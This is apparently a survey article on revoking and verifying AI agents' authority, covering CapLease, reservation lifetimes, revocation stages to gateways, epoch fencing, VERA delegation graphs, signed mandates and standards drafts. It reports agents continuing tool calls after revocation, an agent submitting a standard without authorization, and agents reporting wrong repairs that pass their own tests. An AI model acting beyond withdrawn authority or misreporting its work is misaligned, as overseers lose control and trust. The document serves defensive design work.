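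Agents often make such repeat requests. Xu and colleagues ran three model families through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of an action was uncertain. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of the trials. The rate was 58 percent when the acknowledgement was lost and 46 percent after a timeout.

Their system, CapLease, records the approval itself. Each record links one confirmation by the user to one exact action, including its target and all its details, and then passes through three steps:

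1. **Issue.** CapLease creates the record. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no new permission.
2. **Prepare.** A worker claims the record in one indivisible step, so only one of several competing workers can succeed. CapLease assigns the action a fixed key.
3. **Commit.** The worker sends the request with the key. The payment service returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the approval as spent.

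If the receipt never arrives, the record stays at the prepare step, and the worker retries with the same key. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the service ignores keys, CapLease can't prevent a second payment. With such services, Tong and colleagues' AID-Guard doesn't retry automatically.

In 12,000 tests, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at twelve points, and no action took effect twice as long as the service honoured the key. An ordinary server-side record that followed the same steps worked equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token. CapLease also has to recognise when two differently worded calls would have the same effect. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of such matches it missed in a test from 13.9 percent to 0.9 percent.

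A single-use approval can still become stale before the agent uses it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor. The system it describes cancels the approval when the relevant facts change. CapLease lets the user withdraw an approval, but only until a worker reaches the prepare step. Each of its records also has an end time, so an unused approval eventually expires.

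### How short a reservation can be

Each CommitGate reservation has both limits, since it covers a single change and soon expires. Santos-Grueiro measured how short a reservation's lifetime can be before legitimate requests fail, using bursts of sixteen simultaneous requests. In some tests each request changed a different record, and in others all sixteen tried to change the same one. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded when the approval and resource services ran on separate cloud machines.

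| Reservation lifetime | Sixteen different records | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 96.75% | 6.25% |
| 300 milliseconds | 100% | Not measured |
| 1 second | 100% | 6.25% |
| 10 seconds | Not measured | 6.25% |

When the requests changed different records, expiry caused the failures, and 300 milliseconds was enough to prevent nearly all of them. When they changed the same record, only one in sixteen succeeded (6.25 percent), because each reservation was valid for only one version of the record. The first successful write created a new version, so the service refused the other fifteen requests. A longer reservation can't improve that rate because the old version never comes back. Those fifteen agents would have to read the record again and get new reservations.

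Delays in the client software can also use up a reservation's lifetime. On a desktop computer, where a single process sent all sixteen requests, almost none succeeded within 100 milliseconds, even with different records. The median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. In the cloud tests, giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds. A company with many expired reservations should therefore look for delays in its own software before making reservations last longer.

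The reservation's lifetime doesn't have to cover the model's thinking time, because the agent requests the reservation only once its action is ready. But Santos-Grueiro kept all the cloud machines in one zone, and services further apart would probably need a lifetime longer than 300 milliseconds. At about 50 milliseconds per change, an agent that acts on one request at a time could make only about 20 changes a second.

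## How to tell that a revocation has taken effect

Leases, budgets and short reservations limit what an agent can do when a revocation never reaches it. They also need constant renewal, and they stop work that is still authorized when the issuer is down. If revocations always arrived quickly, issuers could let permissions last much longer and end them only when something changed. Microsoft has moved toward this approach, while Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that many websites use to prove their identity, has moved away from it.

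### Longer tokens and shorter certificates

Entra, Microsoft's login service, issues access tokens that last about an hour by default. Customers complained about the delay between a change in a user's status and its enforcement. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Entra now notifies services such as Exchange and Teams when, for example, an administrator disables an account or a user changes a password, and those services then refuse the user's existing tokens. Because of these notices, Microsoft lets tokens for those services last up to 28 hours. It considers this no less secure, though it warns that a notice may not take effect for up to 15 minutes.

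The security firm ERNW tested the system from outside. Its report, Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), found that 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it checked supported the notices. Even with those 33, Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens, which the notices don't affect. Where the notices worked, Teams and SharePoint usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, and Exchange often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW measured each combination only three times. A ban on connecting from outside approved network addresses took effect instantly every time, because the service already has the rule and can check the address without waiting for a message.

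Only seven of the 33 services issued the longer-lived tokens. At those seven, a thief who triggers none of the listed events could use a stolen token for up to 28 hours, compared with at most 90 minutes for an ordinary token. The events mostly concern a user's whole account. A manager who withdraws approval for a single deployment would trigger none of them.

Let's Encrypt made certificates that last only 160 hours generally available in January 2026. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) gives unreliable revocation as one reason for the short lifetime. If a thief steals a website's key, many visitors remain at risk until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days.

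APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) describes how revocation failed on the web. Issuers first published lists of revoked certificates. One current list has 1,562 entries, and a browser may rely on its copy for nine days before the next list is due. Browsers generally skipped the lists because downloading them took too long. A later method let browsers check a single certificate by sending a request to its issuer, but many programs accepted the certificate if they got no response. An attacker who could block the request could keep a revoked certificate in use. Chrome stopped sending these requests in 2012. Let's Encrypt was still handling about 140,000 a second in early 2025, but it shut the service down that August, mainly because each request revealed which site someone was visiting, as Aas explained in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025).

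Let's Encrypt's short-lived certificates last almost six times as long as Microsoft's long-lived tokens, but each lifetime suits the organization that chose it. Microsoft runs both the issuer and many of the services that accept its tokens, so it can send those services revocation notices and repair any that ignore them. Let's Encrypt doesn't have that control over browsers. A company whose agents use only its own services is more like Microsoft, but once those agents use outside providers, it has the same problem as Let's Encrypt.

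### Six stages of a revocation

An issuer may confirm a revocation long before every service enforces it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to withdraw an access token. Its final draft says that news of a withdrawal might have reached some servers but not others. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. The issuer's success reply means only that the process has begun, and the issuer may send it even if it can't revoke access tokens already in use. An optional second message confirms that the issuer has finished its part, but it doesn't include evidence from the services that accept the tokens.

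Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, worked out what evidence would be enough. They consider agents that reach their tools through gateways, which are programs that allow or refuse each call. Every gateway keeps its own copy of the agent's permission, so a revocation has to reach all of them. Its path has six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation. |
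| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message about it. |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the message. |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the message and stored it. |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and returned a receipt. |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set observation period. |

Under one definition, a revocation is complete when C0, C4 and C5 all hold for a fixed list of gateways. The stages between C0 and C4 only indicate progress.

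The proof that evidence up to C3 can't show whether a revocation is complete compares two possible runs. In both, the issuer records the revocation and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. In the first run, the receiver passes it to every gateway, and they refuse all further calls. In the second, the message to one gateway gets lost, and that gateway lets through a call that changes a file. An observer who sees only the evidence up to C3 sees the same thing in both runs and so must give the same answer. "Complete" would be wrong for the second run, and "not complete" would be wrong for the first.

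The proof leaves two options. The observer can collect evidence from the gateways, or the designers can justify a stronger assumption about them, such as that they refuse any call that lacks a current lease or a recent heartbeat.

### Stored by the receiver, ignored at the gateway

Liu and colleagues then did the second run on 16 rented Amazon servers. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent each revocation to two receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. The test program made 225 calls through the eight gateways, and each call would create a file or a database row if the gateway allowed it. The researchers caused the fault by adding a network rule that blocked messages from B to its gateways and left every other connection working.

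| Condition | Receiver B's response | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Acknowledged, stored and passed on | 0 of 225 |
| B cut off from its gateways | Acknowledged and stored | 112 of 225 |
| Connection restored | Passed on | 0 of 225 |

The researchers ran this sequence 30 times, then repeated all 30 runs on a new set of machines, and got the same numbers every time. In every run, Keycloak had received a success reply from B.

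The test program assigned calls to the gateways in rotation, so the design fixed in advance that B's four gateways would receive 112 of them. The result, just under 50 percent, therefore isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail in real systems, and the repetitions show only that the test was reliable. The test is useful for locating the fault. Restoring one connection was enough to stop every call, so neither the issuer nor the gateways' ability to refuse was at fault.

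In a related test, the receiver polled Keycloak for new revocations instead of waiting for them, and this worked too. But polling couldn't have repaired the original fault, because Keycloak had already recorded B's message as delivered and had nothing left for B to collect. To repair this kind of failure, a sender would have to keep the message pending until the gateways' receipts arrive.

### A live agent after a logout

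The calls in the 16-server test came from a fixed list. To see what an agent would do, the researchers ran the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 mini on ten tasks involving files and databases. After the agent's first tool call finished, but before it received the result, the test program logged the agent's session out of Keycloak and waited until both receivers had the revocation.

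With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation stopped at a receiver, the agent made 344, and the gateways allowed them all. Those calls made 145 changes, all to files and databases, in 16 of the 20 runs.

The difference between 31 and 344 partly reflects the agent's behaviour, because an agent that gets refusals tends to give up sooner. The model was old and weak, and only 4 of the study's 60 runs passed the benchmark's check. A better model might have finished in fewer calls, or made more changes with each. The runs still show that a working agent will use access that the issuer believes has been revoked, which the scripted calls couldn't show.

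The researchers wrote a monitoring program to apply their definition. Before the test, an operator registers the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period. The program then collects receipts from the gateways and separate reports of what changed. It marks the revocation complete only if nothing is missing and no call got through. A late receipt doesn't undo a forbidden change that has already occurred.

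The program correctly judged all eight test cases, only one of which involved a complete revocation. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it was wrong seven times, and a rule that relied on the gateways' receipts was wrong five times. The researchers designed the cases themselves to include faults that the simpler rules can't detect. The program can't detect unregistered gateways, and its result doesn't cover calls made after the observation period ends.

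### Experiments that missed their targets

Two of the study's experiments failed tests that the researchers had set in advance. The first simulated ten ways to spread revocations to 1,000 gateways. Their preferred method sent each revocation directly to the gateways, which could also get it from one another or from a shared log. They compared this with simply having each gateway read the log every ten seconds, and allowed each method at most 8.1 messages per gateway.

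| Share of direct deliveries blocked | Method | Outdated calls allowed per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct delivery with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Reading the log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Direct delivery with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Reading the log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50 percent, the preferred method failed because it exceeded its message limit. It still let through far fewer outdated calls, so an operator who can tolerate 9.5 messages might reasonably choose it.

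Expiry and heartbeats both failed the same simulation at 20 percent. This is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the researchers required each method to deliver an explicit revocation and leave a record that others could check. A permission that lapses after 60 seconds does neither, even though the agent has lost its access. Asking the issuer before every call, and refusing the call if no answer came, also failed. It needed 600 messages per gateway and blocked a fifth of legitimate work.

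The other failed experiment tested a scheduling method that took risk into account. The researchers predicted it would reduce harm and unauthorized changes by at least 30 percent compared with treating everything alike. In 204 benchmark runs, it did slightly worse on both, but the differences were too small and uncertain to show that it was harmful.

### A queued job and a shared worker

A gateway can refuse an agent's next call, but the agent may already have handed work to someone else. Khan's tests found this inside single frameworks, where a tool could finish after its run was cancelled. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang describe a harder case that crosses several services. With departments added for illustration, it goes like this:

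1. An agent working for the sales department reserves an item with an outside provider and puts a job in a queue to complete the purchase.
2. The sales manager cancels the task. The controlling software gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has exited.
3. A worker on another machine takes the job from the queue and buys the item.

All three observations in step 2 were correct, yet the purchase went ahead. Shutting down the worker would have prevented it, but would also have stopped the finance department's jobs, which the worker has valid permission to run. Leaving the worker running is also unsafe, because it might use finance's permission to complete the sales job.

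Zhu and Wang's remedy ends one source of authority and leaves the others in place. It has five steps:

1. The issuer retires the sales permission's current epoch, for example by moving from 4 to 5, and grants nothing more under epoch 4. In the same operation it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 4.
2. Each service that can make changes installs a fence, after which it refuses requests from epoch 4. A service may have accepted an old request before its fence was in place. That action stands, but the service must produce a receipt for it.
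3. The system accounts for every message in transit. Each has its own identifier, and the records must show that a listed job accepted it, that a fence refused it, or that it expired.
4. Shared work moves to another permission where it can. A job that could run on finance's permission alone may switch to it after a new authorization check, provided the operation stays the same. A job that needs permission from both departments has to stop.
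5. The system answers yes, no or cannot tell. It answers no if it finds a live job, a missing message or a change accepted after a fence. It answers "cannot tell" if a service provides no evidence or the records conflict. Waiting longer never turns either answer into a yes.

The third step is necessary because the queue may have nothing left to send and the provider may have no request to process while the purchase order is still travelling between them. If the provider's fence is in place, the order fails when it arrives.

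A yes means the old sales permission can't cause any new change through the listed services. Other work may still be running, and purchases made before the fences went up remain in force unless someone reverses them.

Zhu and Wang proved that the method never gives a false yes if its assumptions hold. The assumptions are demanding because the list of services must be complete, and each service must enforce its fence and keep accurate records. Their tests were much narrower than the proof, covering 17 cases on a local system that contacted no real providers and recorded effects without carrying them out.

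The most useful of those cases isolate the fence's effect. A worker scheduled an action, received and acknowledged a cancellation, then tried to carry out the action anyway. Cancellation alone didn't stop it, and neither did retiring the epoch without a fence. With both the new epoch and the fence, the service refused the action, even after a restart. All 17 cases came out as predicted. A separately written checking program confirmed the results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide errors. This is good evidence that the program being tested follows its rules, but a real queue or payment provider might not offer the fences and receipts they require.

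### Withdrawing one link in a delegation graph

To enforce a revocation across many agents, someone must first determine which agents should lose access. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats each delegation as a link in a graph. Suppose a company authorizes agents A and B, both delegate work to C, and C delegates to D. If A withdraws its delegation, C and D still have permission through B.

VERA finds the agents to revoke by removing the link and checking which agents no longer have any path from a trusted starting point:

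```
agents to revoke = agents reachable before − agents reachable after
```

In this example the result is empty. A simpler rule, which revokes C and everything below it, would wrongly revoke both C and D. Another common rule applies a revocation only inside the organisation that made it. If B had never delegated to C, and D belonged to another company, that rule would revoke C but fail to revoke D.

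The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals using records from working LangGraph programs. In 320 cases, a shared agent had another valid source of permission. VERA preserved the agent's permission in all 320, and the rule that revokes everything below preserved it in none. The rule limited to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed between organisations. These perfect scores follow from VERA's definition of the right answer, and the records came from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times. The results show that the simpler rules fail on ordinary agent workflows, but not how often companies encounter such cases.

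Withdrawals made together can also cause a program to miss agents it should revoke. Suppose A and B both withdraw permission from C. If the program checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds that C still has the other link both times, and revokes nobody. It has to remove both links before checking. When Liu, Yu and Jiang tested nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, checking them separately missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the sets. This matters in an emergency, when a company is likely to withdraw many permissions at once.

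The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures that prove the result takes almost half a second, but a service needs to do that only when a revocation arrives, not at every call.

VERA treats any one source of permission as enough. It would need a different rule for an agent that requires approval from two departments. Zhu and Wang's method can represent that requirement. VERA also leaves delivery to other software. In the purchasing example, it would correctly preserve the worker's permission from finance, but it wouldn't find the sales job already in the queue.

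### Services that cannot receive a revocation

None of these methods can make a service act on a revocation message it never receives. Liu and colleagues state that this limit applies to every revocation system without a guaranteed delivery time, and better monitoring doesn't remove it. If a network partition cuts off a gateway that still accepts the agent's permission, the issuer can see that the gateway's receipt is missing but can't make the gateway refuse the agent's next call.

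A service may be reachable but provide no evidence of whether it has dropped an old job or is about to carry it out. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can reliably distinguish these two cases, so their method has to return "cannot tell".

Expiry still works here because the service already has the end time when it loses contact. Expiry matters most for tokens that services verify entirely on their own. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that such tokens are extremely hard or impossible to revoke, and that checking with an issuer each time adds delay. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that authority has ended, but only with a trusted clock whose error has a known limit. The expiry must also cover any work derived from the permission, such as the purchase already in the queue.

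Under common law, a company can still be held to a deal its agent makes after the company has revoked the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this can happen if the company presented the agent as authorized and the supplier dealt with it in good faith, without notice of the revocation. The paper proposes recording when each business partner's system receives the revocation, and agreeing in advance who pays for losses before then.

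Revocation can end authority early, but expiry limits how long a service cut off from the issuer will keep accepting it. Suppose a token lasts an hour and a revocation normally takes five minutes to arrive. Services in contact with the issuer stop accepting the token after five minutes, and any service that is cut off stops within the hour. If the token lasted 28 hours, a service that was cut off could accept it until the next day. Administrators of Microsoft's system can avoid this while keeping revocation notices. Insinuator recommends turning on a setting for how often users must sign in, which returns the longer tokens to a lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes.

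## What outsiders need in order to verify an agent's mandate

The storage in the two-node example can refuse node A's request by comparing 33 with 34. It doesn't need information about A's identity or job, because both numbers come from a trusted lock service. An AI agent often sends requests to a bank, a code host or a website that shares no such service with the agent's owner, so the bank can't tell from a number alone whether a customer asked for a payment.

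Many outside services can't tell that an agent is involved. South and colleagues explain in their report for the OpenID Foundation that agents often act under their users' identities, so a service's records show the user making every request. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest to distinguish from users because they click the same buttons a person would. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have these agents sign their web requests. The signature identifies the platform running the agent but doesn't show what the user has allowed.

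A valid account doesn't prove that an agent has a mandate either. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes an agent and a person who wrote a proposed internet standard together and submitted it through GitHub. The records showed a valid contributor, but the working group responsible had never authorized the submission.

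### The contents of a mandate

*Agent Authenticator*, the design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware, includes a signed mandate that limits what the agent may do. The table adapts this mandate to the release agent and adds illustrative details. A fingerprint here is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.

| Question | The release agent's mandate |
|---|---|
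| Who granted it? | The release manager, identified by a public key |
| To which agent? | The release agent, identified by the fingerprint of its own key |
| For what action? | Installing version 7, identified by the fingerprint of its package, on the company's live servers |
| Under what conditions? | The tests have passed for this exact package |
| For how long? | From 09:00 to 10:00 |
| May the agent pass it on? | Yes, but only for fewer servers or a shorter time |
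| Where can a service check for a withdrawal? | Under approval number 812 in the company's approval system |

The manager signs the whole record, so changing any line invalidates the signature. A thief who copies the mandate still can't use it, because the service sends a fresh random value that only the holder of the agent's private key can sign. In *Agent Authenticator*, each signature also includes a counter that must increase. If it doesn't, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes the credential.

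The signature also has to cover the exact request. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. The designers fixed this with a single signature over both. DPoP, a standard that ties a token to its holder's key, uses a proof that covers the request's type and web address but not its contents, as Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from Cloudflare. If a faulty program changed "version 7" to "version 8" in the contents, the proof would still be valid.

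An outside service also has to know whose key signed the mandate. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on the identity providers that already handle logins. The user logs in, registers the agent with the provider, and signs a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one the agent. Any service that trusts the provider can then check all three. The tokens establish who the manager is, but not that the company lets this manager approve releases. The company's own deployment service can keep a list of approvers, but an outside code host would have to get that information from the company.

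The conditions must be precise enough for ordinary software to check. If a user tells an agent to avoid "sensitive data", two services might interpret that differently. South, Marro and colleagues suggest having a language model translate such instructions into exact rules about files and services, which the user reviews before they take effect. For the release agent, a service can check that "the tests have passed" only if the testing system signs a result for that package.

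### Checking with and without the issuer

Suppose the manager withdraws the approval at 09:20 and the agent presents its mandate at 09:30. The deployment service can check the mandate in two ways.

If the outsider checks offline, it verifies the manager's signature, the agent's key, the package's fingerprint, the test result and the time. All are in order, so it installs version 7. The mandate hasn't changed since the manager signed it at 09:00, so checking it can't reveal the later withdrawal.

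If the service checks online, it looks up approval 812, finds the withdrawal and refuses. But if the approval system is down, the service can't distinguish a withdrawn approval from a valid one. It can refuse everything, which stops legitimate releases, or accept what the offline check allows. Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing by default. They allow exceptions that the designers have justified beforehand, such as emergency access.

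The same choice arises with access tokens. Parecki distinguishes self-contained tokens, which a service can verify without contacting the issuer, from reference tokens, which only point to a record the issuer keeps. The issuer can revoke a reference token by deleting the record. To revoke a self-contained token, it needs another measure, such as publishing a compact list of token statuses. If the deployment service downloaded this list every five minutes, it would learn of the 09:20 withdrawal by 09:25 and refuse the agent at 09:30. If the issuer had a brief outage, the service could keep working with a list that was a few minutes old.

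*Agent Authenticator*'s third option, for risky actions, is to ask the person again. The manager's phone shows the exact action, and approval covers only that action. At 09:30 the manager would presumably decline. The method works only if the manager is available and reads the request. South and colleagues' OpenID report recommends a similar method, called CIBA, for agents that need permission hours or days into a task. *AI Identity* (2026) objects that CIBA can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. The objection is strong for routine actions but much weaker for a production release, which a company might make a few times a day.

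Checking online that a mandate is still valid is worth the delay when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The mandate could still be revoked in the short gap between the check and the action, unless the service performs both as a single operation.

### Narrowing a mandate for a helper

At 09:25, five minutes after the withdrawal, the release agent asks a helper to update server 3. The helper should get permission for only that server and only ten minutes. The agent can narrow its permission without contacting anyone if the permission is a macaroon, a type of token designed for this.

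The issuer builds the macaroon with a one-way function, H, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. It starts from a secret key, *k*, that it shares with the deployment service:

```
s0 = H(k,  "approval 812")
s1 = H(s0, "install version 7 only")
s2 = H(s1, "before 10:00")
```

The agent receives the three pieces of text and the last result, s2. It never receives *k*, s0 or s1. To make a narrower token for the helper, it continues the chain:

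```
s3 = H(s2, "server 3 only")
s4 = H(s3, "before 09:35")
```

The helper receives all five pieces of text and s4. When the helper sends its request, the deployment service recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the result with s4 and checks that every condition holds. If the helper deletes "before 09:35", the service's calculation ends at s3, which doesn't match. The helper can't work backwards from s4 to s3, so it can add limits but can't remove any.

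Anyone who has *k* can also create new macaroons, so an issuer wouldn't want to share it with an outside bank. Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures, so a bank can check a Biscuit with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to create one.

With both formats, as with any offline check, a service can miss a revocation. The agent created the helper's token after the manager had withdrawn the approval, and the approval system has no record of the token. South and colleagues call revocation in such chains "largely unsolved" in their OpenID report. Every narrowed macaroon still contains approval number 812, so a service that looked up the number would refuse them all. It would then depend on the issuer again.

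The online alternative is token exchange, part of OAuth, the standard that many websites use to let one program access a user's account on another. The agent sends its token to the issuer and asks for one with narrower permissions for the helper. The issuer returns a token that identifies the manager and the helper, and can also list the agents in between. At 09:25 the issuer would have a record of the withdrawal and could refuse the request.

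Each handover then takes an extra exchange of messages and fails if the issuer is down. The issuer's policy also determines how narrow the new token is, as Silverlock notes, whereas the holder of a macaroon can only narrow it. If the agent had made the exchange at 09:19, the helper's token would have remained valid until it expired, unless the deployment service also checked for withdrawals.

### A signed mandate for a purchase

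Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, has some of the most detailed rules for mandates that outsiders check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes an open mandate, which sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, from a closed one, which covers one exact order. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent may buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200:

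1. A trusted screen, which no language model controls, shows the user these limits. Once the user agrees, it signs an open mandate that contains the limits, the agent's public key and an end time one hour away.
2. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs the order.
3. The agent uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that order.
4. The company that supplies the payment details checks both mandates. The agent's key must match the one in the open mandate, and the price and shop must be within the limits.
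5. The shop makes its own check of the goods and completes the sale.

Each mandate has two parts. The shop receives the part about the goods, and the payment companies receive the part with the price limit. The agent must reveal to each of them only the limits it needs to check.

AP2 recommends setting the earliest end time that still lets the agent finish its task, but the field is optional. If the user in this example changed their mind after ten minutes, the signatures and limits would remain valid for another 50 minutes. A shop that is unsure whether an order meets the user's conditions can require the user to come back and confirm it.

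The protocol also bars the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of its previous attempt, which is a sensible way to handle a lost reply. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment company couldn't rely on the agent to follow the rule and would need its own record of used mandates. Repeat purchases need such a record anyway, because a mandate can set a total budget and someone has to add up the payments. AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

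### Standards and drafts in late 2026

Most of the proposals for verifying an agent's authority are still unfinished, and they handle expiry and revocation differently.

| Proposal | Status | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | Research proposal, January 2025 | An end time in the token | An address in the token for checking or requesting revocation |
| OpenID Foundation report | Recommendations, October 2025 | An end time and a limit on the number of uses | Notices to services, and deletion of the agent's identity |
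| Shared Signals Framework | Version 1.0 of the specification | Left to the tokens | Notices to services |
| Global Token Revocation | Individual draft, expired August 2026 | Left to the tokens | One request ends all of a user's tokens |
| AP2 | Version 0.2, now with an industry body | An optional end time, as short as the task allows | The shop can require the user to confirm again |

The Shared Signals Framework defines how one organization tells another about a security event, such as the end of a user's session. A revocation notice can arrive within seconds, but the receiving service still has to act on it, and some services may store the notice without enforcing it at their gateways. *Agent Authenticator* uses the same notices to destroy the agent's keys. The agent then can't sign in anywhere with those keys, even at a service that never received the notice. Access tokens tied to the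 keys through DPoP also stop working, because each request needs a fresh proof signed with the key. The design's author hasn't yet built a full version.

Parecki's draft is too broad for the release example because it would end all the manager's tokens and require a new login, when the manager only wanted to stop one deployment. It requires the issuer to revoke refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, but only recommends revoking access tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, never endorsed the draft.

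Another IETF draft, AAuth, adds a record of the agent's task, called a mission, that can accompany a request from one service to the next. Silverlock describes it as a work in progress, and Bucci and colleagues criticise it because it doesn't yet support narrowing a permission at each handover. A third draft, AIMS, covers an agent from creation to removal, but according to *AI Identity*, its security sections have yet to be written.

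The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST has since planned the project. Bucci and colleagues compared NIST's work with their own and concluded that NIST's covers how to manage credentials but not when an agent's task should end if its credential is still valid.

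Payments may get a common standard sooner, because the companies involved are already working on one. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*). The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment rules.

Many existing services can't verify an agent's mandate. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Of these, 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth. A fixed key doesn't identify the agent or its task, so a service that receives one has no mandate to check. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that even the newer standards,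 MCP's authorization rules and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), standardize only broad permissions. A broad permission to deploy software wouldn't distinguish version 7 from version 8.

### Authority that was valid when issued

Bucci and colleagues argue that most of this work checks authority at the wrong time. A service may verify that a credential was properly issued without checking whether the reason for issuing it still holds. They call this a check-to-use gap in the delegation itself and want standards to specify what a service must check when an agent acts.

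A credential can outlast the task it was issued for. Software can renew a token automatically all night, but "a token refreshed at 3 AM does not re-authorize the mission" that someone approved the previous morning. If another engineer has already fixed the problem that version 7 was meant to solve, the release agent's task is over, but its mandate is still valid and nobody has withdrawn it. An online check wouldn't catch this, because the approval system would correctly report that approval 812 still stands.

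Silverlock's design deals with part of this by giving each task a maximum duration that renewing the credential can't extend. That limits how long an agent can continue with a finished task, but the service still needs a person or another program to report that the task ended early.

Bucci and colleagues also consider a person who can no longer withdraw a permission because they are ill, unreachable or incapacitated. They propose that services receive a signal about the person's condition, with five levels from normal to permanently incapacitated. An agent could continue as planned during a short absence. If the person became impaired, the agent would stop accepting their new instructions. If they stopped responding altogether, control would pass to someone they had chosen in advance.

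This is the least developed part of the proposal. Software would have to infer a person's condition from how they normally behave and respond, and the draft doesn't specify who would be authorized to decide. A wrong decision could lock a healthy person out of their own agent. For the release agent, a short mandate that the manager must personally renew would be simpler, since it would lapse if the manager fell ill. But if an agent pays for someone's care, a lapse could leave the bills unpaid while that person can't renew the mandate.

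## How far the comparison between nodes and agents holds

Engineers developed leases, epochs and fencing for machines such as database servers. Using the same methods for an agent that deploys software or pays someone's bills assumes that nodes and agents fail in similar ways.

### What nodes and agents share

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) identifies four properties that teams of agents share with groups of nodes. Each member works from local information, coordinates with the others through messages, works at the same time as they do, and can stall or make errors. Under these conditions an agent, like node A, can act on old information because it has received nothing to show that the information is out of date.

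The researchers also tested the comparison by giving coding projects to teams of one to five agents. Amdahl's law, a standard formula for groups of processors, gives the limit on how much extra machines can speed up a job. If half the work must run in sequence, adding machines can at most double the speed. As the formula predicts, the teams gained most on projects with many independent parts and almost nothing on projects whose parts depended on one another. This is good evidence for the comparison, but it concerns speed, not permissions.

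The case for applying the comparison to permissions is simpler, because the check doesn't depend on why a node or agent acted on stale authority. A deployment service can reject a withdrawn approval whether the agent missed the notice, forgot it or ignored it, just as a store can refuse token 33 whether A froze or lost its connection. Such a check is even more useful for agents, since a language model's reasons are harder to inspect than a database program's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends one at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handovers.

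Meiklejohn called the structural parallels strong. But he was unsure about applying his field's remedies to agents, partly because agents, unlike database copies, make confident decisions on incomplete information.

### A holder that is misled or looks for another route

Engineers call a node that sends false messages Byzantine. Raft and Paxos assume that there are none. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the usual figures for group size: a group needs 2*f* + 1 nodes to survive *f* crashes and 3*f* + 1 to survive *f* Byzantine nodes, so it needs three nodes to survive one crash and four to survive one Byzantine node.

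Agents often fail more like Byzantine nodes than crashed ones. An agent can report a repair that passes the agent's own tests but is wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from agents under an attacker's control, and notes that other agents can't tell the two apart. Adding machines may not solve this, because *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that the classical Byzantine algorithms assume predictable, verifiable behaviour, which language models lack.

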